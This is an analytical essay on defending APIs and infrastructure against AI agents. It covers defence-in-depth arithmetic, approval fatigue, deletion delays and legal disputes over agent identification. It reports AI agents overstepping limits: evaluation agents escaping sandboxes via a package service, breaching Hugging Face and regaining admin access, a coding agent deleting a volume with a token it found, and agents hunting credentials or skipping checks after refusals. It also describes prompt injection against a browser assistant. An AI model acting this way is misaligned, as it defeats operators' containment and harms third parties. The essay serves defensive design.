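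*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the incident as an incomplete application of sound principles. OpenAI blocked direct connections from the sandboxes, but mediation was incomplete because Artifactory could still send requests to the internet on an agent's behalf. An agent with permission to fetch packages could therefore, in effect, use the internet. Artifactory's shared storage also connected runs that should have been separate.

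This best explains why the July repair failed. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws in the service, but the service could still reach both the agents and the outside world, so the next flaw had the same effect. A more lasting repair would have removed the connection, as OpenAI eventually did.

After almost any breach, somebody can name a principle the system violated, so on this reading it is hard for an incident to count as evidence against the principles. The paper concedes that complete containment is difficult to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. It also points out that explicit rules improve steadily. If an operator narrows what the rules permit, everything they excluded before stays excluded, provided the enforcing software is correct. That condition is important here because these agents attacked the software that confined them.

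OpenAI concludes that the threat model has changed and that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attackers' attention. Agents can pass on discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. This helps to explain the speed of the attack on Hugging Face, which processes files uploaded by strangers and therefore had to expect hostile ones.

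OpenAI's interpretation gives less weight to its own decisions. The company ran models skilled at hacking beside a shared service with some safeguards off, and let the evaluation continue after an alert. It admits that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response, but it has an interest in presenting the incident as a new kind of attack rather than a design error. Most of its planned repairs are conventional, such as stricter network isolation, stronger sandboxes and more monitoring. Few attackers could afford the computing behind the whole chain of events, which JFrog puts at 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip).

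Horatau is probably right that a better design would have prevented the escape in May. But a designer could have justified that design only by assuming a caller that never stops looking for a way out, the assumption OpenAI now recommends.

### The arithmetic of several layers

Defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards, is the usual answer to a caller that may defeat any one of them. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

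A 0.1% success rate is low for a single attempt but not for a caller that keeps trying. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Now suppose that a shared weakness, such as one stolen administrator password, defeats all three layers at once in 5% of attempts. About 5.1% of attempts (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) then get through, roughly fifty times as many as before. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth layer with the same 10% miss rate.

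| Layers | Share of attempts that get through | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 65% | Almost certain |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Four, independent | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Three, with a 5% shared cause | 5.1% | 41% | Almost certain |
| Four, with a 5% shared cause | 5.0% | 40% | Almost certain |

A fourth layer of safeguards adds a lot of protection if the layers fail independently. If they share a cause of failure, it adds almost none, so the operator should remove that cause first.

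The last two rows assume that the shared cause arises independently at each attempt, as when a tired reviewer approves something unread. An undiscovered flaw, by contrast, persists across attempts. If 5% of systems have a flaw that defeats every layer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen system is about 65%, only slightly higher than without the flaw. But adding layers cannot reduce that chance below 5%.

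Real attempts are not independent either. OpenAI's agents shared what had worked, so one agent's failed attempt could improve another's next attempt. The 63% figure is too optimistic for callers like these.

By the same arithmetic, a caller facing three independent layers has a 1% chance of success if it gets only 10 attempts instead of 1,000. An operator could reduce the attempts that far by ending a run after a few suspicious failures, or by setting up the agent to make a hundredth as many, which OpenAI's preliminary result suggests is possible. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts, which measures on the caller lower, multiplied by the share that get through, which repairs lower.

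Detection reduces the number of attempts only if it leads someone to intervene. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

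### What makes layers independent

Two safeguards are independent if the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Engineers can test this by giving a tester control of the first and checking whether the second still works. PocketOS's backups would have failed such a test because they disappeared with the volume.

OpenAI's sandboxes and network controls looked separate, but both made an exception for the same service, Artifactory, so a flaw in that service defeated both. On 9 July, an agent that had already broken out of its own sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the attempt, as intended, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

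Credentials can also connect layers. Axios reports that the agents that attacked OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Operators should not count a monitor as a separate layer if the agents it watches can obtain its credentials.

The clean-up was also unfinished. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. If a repair closes the original flaw but leaves such material behind, the next caller can use it even if it has never communicated with the first.

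In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single sandbox, service or machine. It limits network access at the sandbox and again, separately, in the surrounding cluster. It also prevents agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits. This addresses the July failure directly, but OpenAI says some of the changes are still under way and has published no test of the whole design.

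Two layers that rely on the same judgement are not independent, even if they use different software. An AI reviewer may share the objections of the agent it reviews, as Lynch and colleagues found when Claude models judged a Claude model. The people who respond to alerts are also a shared layer. OpenAI's monitoring tool and its internal team both detected the agents' activity, but neither detection led to a decision to stop it.

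The most independent safeguard in the incident was Hugging Face's monitoring, run by its own staff. It detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. The detection came too late to prevent the break-in, but it cut off the agents and produced the evidence that later linked the two investigations.

### Repairing flaws with AI

Defenders of interface repair can reply that owners have capable models too. If an agent can find an unknown flaw in a package service, its maker can run a similar agent first and fix the flaws it finds.

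JFrog did roughly this after the fact. The release notes for its repaired version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, as Willison noted in July. JFrog updated its cloud customers itself, while those who run their own copy had to install the new version. But these eight were not the only flaws in Artifactory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), dated 28 August, concerns another, which attackers were reportedly already using.

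The largest body of evidence comes from a project in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand serious ones in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

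Fixing the flaws went more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few had been patched and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details others would need to check its data. Anthropic answers that many of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, which is partly convincing. But it also accepts that it was adding to the load of people who already had too much to repair.

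Companies that fix their own code do better. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a less capable model. An API's owner can usually fix its own code too. Even so, a fast repair did not keep the agents contained in July. OpenAI repaired its package service in two days, but the agents escaped again about a day after the evaluations restarted.

AI also helps defenders notice and understand an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with spotting the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender examining attack commands from an attacker writing them, so Hugging Face used an open model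 on its own machines.

An owner has some advantages over an attacker. It can read its own code, look for flaws before release, and fix a flaw permanently, which forces the attacker to find a new one. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the owner missed. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton recommended that companies let agents write security fixes to keep up with attackers (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI is also developing agents that continuously attack its own research systems to find the next gap. It will have to contain those agents too, since the ones that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a security test.

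## Where hardening the interface and restricting the caller conflict

An operator can usually repair an API and restrict the agents that call it at the same time, but sometimes one measure interferes with the other. A special route for agents can distract the operator from the ordinary route, which agents also use, and a repair that protects everyone also slows down callers who pose no risk.

### A safer route that agents can skip

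Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway was already building with agents in mind. Abdelwahab describes a dashboard assistant that holds every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. Railway also wrote "skills", which are instructions for coding agents on what an environment is and what to check before deploying. None of this helped PocketOS, because its agent had found a token that worked on the older API, which deleted volumes immediately.

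Abdelwahab wants agents to use the routes Railway designed for them instead of the raw API. Railway can recommend this but can't enforce it while the raw API stays open, because a request with a person's token looks the same whether the person or an agent sent it.

Closing the old route would break the deployment scripts that depend on it. Railway's 48-hour delay was a better fix because it applies to the deletion itself, whichever route the request takes. If a delay would not make an operation safe, an API's owner could remove only the permission for that operation from existing tokens and have customers request it again. Most scripts would keep working, and the owner could check its logs to see which customers to warn. A separate route for agents would still give investigators a clearer record, but safety would no longer depend on agents choosing it.

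### May a service demand that agents identify themselves?

Amazon has tried to make agents identify themselves. It sued Perplexity in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop while logged in as the user. Comet presented itself to Amazon as Google Chrome. Amazon's store is a website, not an API, but Amazon had the same problem as Railway because it received a valid login and could not tell who was using it.

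Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter before the suit, Amazon (2025) argued that this concealment interfered with how it manages security risks.

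A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

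On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction, for reasons McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could turn customers who use agents into criminals.

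In their narrow ruling, the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, for violating its conditions of use.

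So a service in those states can write the demand into its terms and block the agents it catches, but on facts like these, it probably can't use the federal anti-hacking law against the company that made the agent.

Amazon's worry about hijacked agents is well founded. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a Reddit page. Text planted on the page led Comet to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. The demand could improve security, because if Amazon knew that an agent was shopping, it could ask the customer to confirm any new delivery address.

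The same essay, by a former Mozilla engineer, objects that websites have long used user-agent strings to discriminate against particular browsers, which is why Vivaldi, and often Brave, also present themselves as Chrome. A site that could dictate its visitors' software could forbid ad blockers too. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because sellers pay it to show their products near the top of a search, and an agent can ignore those placements. It wants more than a label, since it asked Meta to remove its store from Muse entirely, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

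A service may reasonably ask agents to identify themselves, but it should not rely on the answer. A developer who expects the service to block agents has a reason to hide theirs, and an attacker would ignore the request anyway. The service still has to protect accounts from agents posing as the customer, and a sudden change of address is better evidence of trouble than the browser's name. It would also get more honest answers if it offered something in return, such as a token that lets an agent search and fill a basket but leaves the purchase to the customer.

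### What a delay costs callers who were never a risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosting company's customers delete 200,000 volumes a month. Delaying each deletion by 48 hours costs $0.02, or $4,000 a month in total. Two of the month's deletions are accidents that would cost $50,000 each if they went through. If someone cancels both in time, the delay saves $100,000, which is 25 times its cost.

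The answer reverses if one of the numbers changes enough:

| What changes | Monthly cost of the delay | Monthly loss prevented | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Each delay costs $0.50 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Break-even |
| Each delay costs $1.00 | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| One accident every two years | $4,000 | $2,083 | No |
| Each accident costs $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | No |
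| Customers cancel only 1 accident in 50 in time | $4,000 | $2,000 | No |

The cost of each delay depends largely on the size of the volume. At a hypothetical storage price of $0.10 per gigabyte per month, a two-day delay costs $0.02 for a 3 GB volume, $0.50 for 75 GB and $1.00 for 150 GB. The totals also don't show who pays. If the host pays for storage and its customers bear the losses from accidents, the host's own accounts would show $4,000 of expense and no saving.

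Suppose each delay costs $1, but 190,000 of the deletions are automated clean-up of temporary volumes. Delaying only the other 10,000 costs $10,000 and still prevents both accidents. The exemption should depend on the volume, not the caller, because if the host exempted scripts, an agent holding a script's token would also be exempt. If customers instead mark a volume as temporary when they create it, no caller can immediately destroy a production volume unless somebody has wrongly marked it as temporary.

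The caller must not be able to change the mark. In a Hacker News discussion of the PocketOS deletion, one commenter described a similar setting at AWS called "deletion protection". A customer turns it on for a valuable resource, and anyone who wants to delete that resource must first send a separate request to turn it off. Another commenter replied that an agent would send both requests, and that the remedy has to be permissions. Requiring a different token to change that setting would combine the two ideas.

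Delaying deletion can also conflict with European data protection law, which lets people require an organisation, in many circumstances, to erase their personal data without undue delay. A third commenter complained of companies that merely hide such data and delete it eventually. A two-day delay is unlikely to be a problem, since organisations generally have a month to respond to these requests, but a "soft delete" with no end date could be. A host can avoid this by immediately hiding the data from everyone and destroying it on a fixed date. Hiding it immediately would also help a customer who has published a password by mistake.

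### Approvals that nobody reads

Crane wanted a person to confirm every destructive operation. But when a script makes the call, nobody is there to confirm it, and an agent can often supply the confirmation itself. Even when a person is there, they may stop reading the confirmation requests.

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

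A coding study hired 1,053 testers without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own databases might do better. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking fastest from the start. Still, a safeguard that fails about 19 times out of 20 late in a session would need to improve a great deal to be worth relying on.

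Asking for permission more often can also lead people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model judge the agent's riskier actions. In the design it described first, a quick filter that leans towards blocking checks each action, and the model reconsiders any it flags. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages it has read. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or text planted in a file, to get an action approved. Anthropic's tests on its own staff's work suggest that an agent would have about four of every 1,000 actions wrongly blocked.

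Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused 6 of the 116 that it let through, so adding them as a second layer would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the second model is still not a reference monitor. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the earlier version missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That is sensible, but it will work only if those changes don't arrive among dozens of harmless requests.

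People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve more at once. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest users had read the plans.

An API can also ask the question at that level by showing a preview of the change. A commenter on Hacker News built APIs that return each preview with a one-time code for carrying out the change. If the resources change before the code is used, the caller needs a new one. To keep an agent from approving its own change, the API should send the preview and the code to a person through another channel. If the owner requires this only for operations that a delay can't make reversible, people will get few enough requests to keep reading them.

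### Error messages that help the wrong caller

Anthropic's log of incidents describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another agent failed a pre-deployment check and retried with an option that skips it. A more helpful refusal might have prevented the search, for example "This token can only edit domains. Ask the account owner if you need more access." Privilege labels also help, since they led most models in Parkinson and colleagues' study to choose powerful tools less often. But a thief who receives the same refusal learns what a stolen token can do, and the labels show the thief which tool to steal access to next.

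In most cases the thief gains less from an explanation than the honest caller does. A thief can often learn a token's permissions by trying it, and the API's documentation is usually public. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a system's security should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests of ScopeGate, explanations did not help the attacking model, because it could not add an account to the approved list by learning that the account was missing. Explanations are riskier when a model decides whether to allow a request, since an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model accepts it.

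Limiting the number of attempts is the best compromise. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. In the earlier design, it ended the program if no user was present. An honest agent usually needs only one or two explanations, while an attacker may need hundreds. The limit should cover all of an operator's agents together, since they can share what they learn.

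The refusal should give the rule and a permitted next step, but not reveal whether another customer's volume exists or where to find a more powerful token. An operator can likewise limit the privilege labels an agent sees to those for tools it already has permission to use.

### "User error" and "rogue AI"

Each of these explanations can be partly true and still excuse someone from making a repair. When Amazon called the Kiro disruption "user error", it blamed an engineer's permissions rather than the AI tool it sells. Abdelwahab opens by comparing the incident to a television programme in which an AI "goes rogue" and deletes all the code, which directs attention to the agent and away from an API that deleted a volume on request. To Railway's credit, the same post announces the repair.

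Many commenters on Hacker News blamed Crane. One agreed that Crane was more at fault than Railway, but had learned from experience that users will delete things by mistake however many prompts they see. That commenter recommended delaying deletions by a few hours, even where the accident is entirely the user's fault. This seems right, since the person who caused an accident may not be the one who can most easily prevent the next.

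In law and economics, the "cheapest cost avoider" is whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Railway was the cheapest cost avoider for immediate deletion, because it already had a working delay and could extend it to every customer at once, whereas each customer would have had to arrange protection separately. When an agent uses a token it happens to find, the cheapest cost avoider is probably the maker of the agent's software, because Railway can't see where a token came from. Auto mode's default rules, for example, require the second model to block searches for usable credentials. PocketOS was best placed to check whether it had a recent backup outside Railway. The accident therefore called for at least three repairs, by three different parties.

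In its request for a rehearing in the Perplexity case, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). Six months earlier, it had called the involvement of its own AI tool, Kiro, in an outage a coincidence. The cases differ because Amazon controls Kiro but not Perplexity's agent, Comet, but each argument favoured Amazon. If Amazon is best placed to protect its store, there is also reason to expect it to protect customers' accounts from hijacked agents. It could require confirmation of new addresses for all its customers at once. Only Perplexity can change how Comet handles planted text, and that repair would protect Comet's users on every website.

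### Questions for an analyst

An analyst can work through these questions for each operation. They start with the ones that need no information about the caller.

1. How much harm can one valid request do, and how much can a thousand do?
2. Who can undo it, for how long, and would they notice in time?
3. Can the API's owner reduce the harm for every caller at a lower cost than the loss it would prevent?
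4. Which of the remaining limits depend on facts that are missing from the request, and who knows those facts?
5. What will the caller do after a refusal, and how many attempts can one operator's agents make in total?
6. Which decisions need a person, and are there few enough for that person to read them all?
7. Who can repair each remaining fault most cheaply?

Requests to read suppliers' invoices don't change any data, but a thousand of them could copy every supplier's bank details, and nobody can undo a leak. The API's owner can easily leave those details out unless the caller asks for them, and can limit the number of records read per day across all of an operator's tokens. The remaining risk depends on where the agent can send what it has read. The operator should restrict those destinations, because it knows what they are and the API's owner usually doesn't. Asking a person to approve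 each read would only teach them to approve requests without checking.

A customer can reverse a volume deletion if the API waits 48 hours before carrying it out. The API's owner should apply the delay to every caller, exempt volumes that customers have marked as temporary, and prevent the token that requests a deletion from overriding the delay. It should also cap total deletions across all callers. Somebody at the customer's firm has to read the notice of a pending deletion in time to cancel it, so the host should not bury it among notices about temporary volumes. The operator should still stop an agent that keeps looking for another way to delete the data.

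Paying an approved supplier's $4,800 invoice may be irreversible. The payment service can limit the amount and recipient for any caller, but only the firm can check whether it owes the money. The firm should send a person only the invoices that match no delivery record. If that leaves five a day instead of a hundred, the person can read each one. Before letting the agent pay any invoices, the firm should test it on realistic ones, including some the firm does not owe. The firm should also suspend the agent after a few refused payments.
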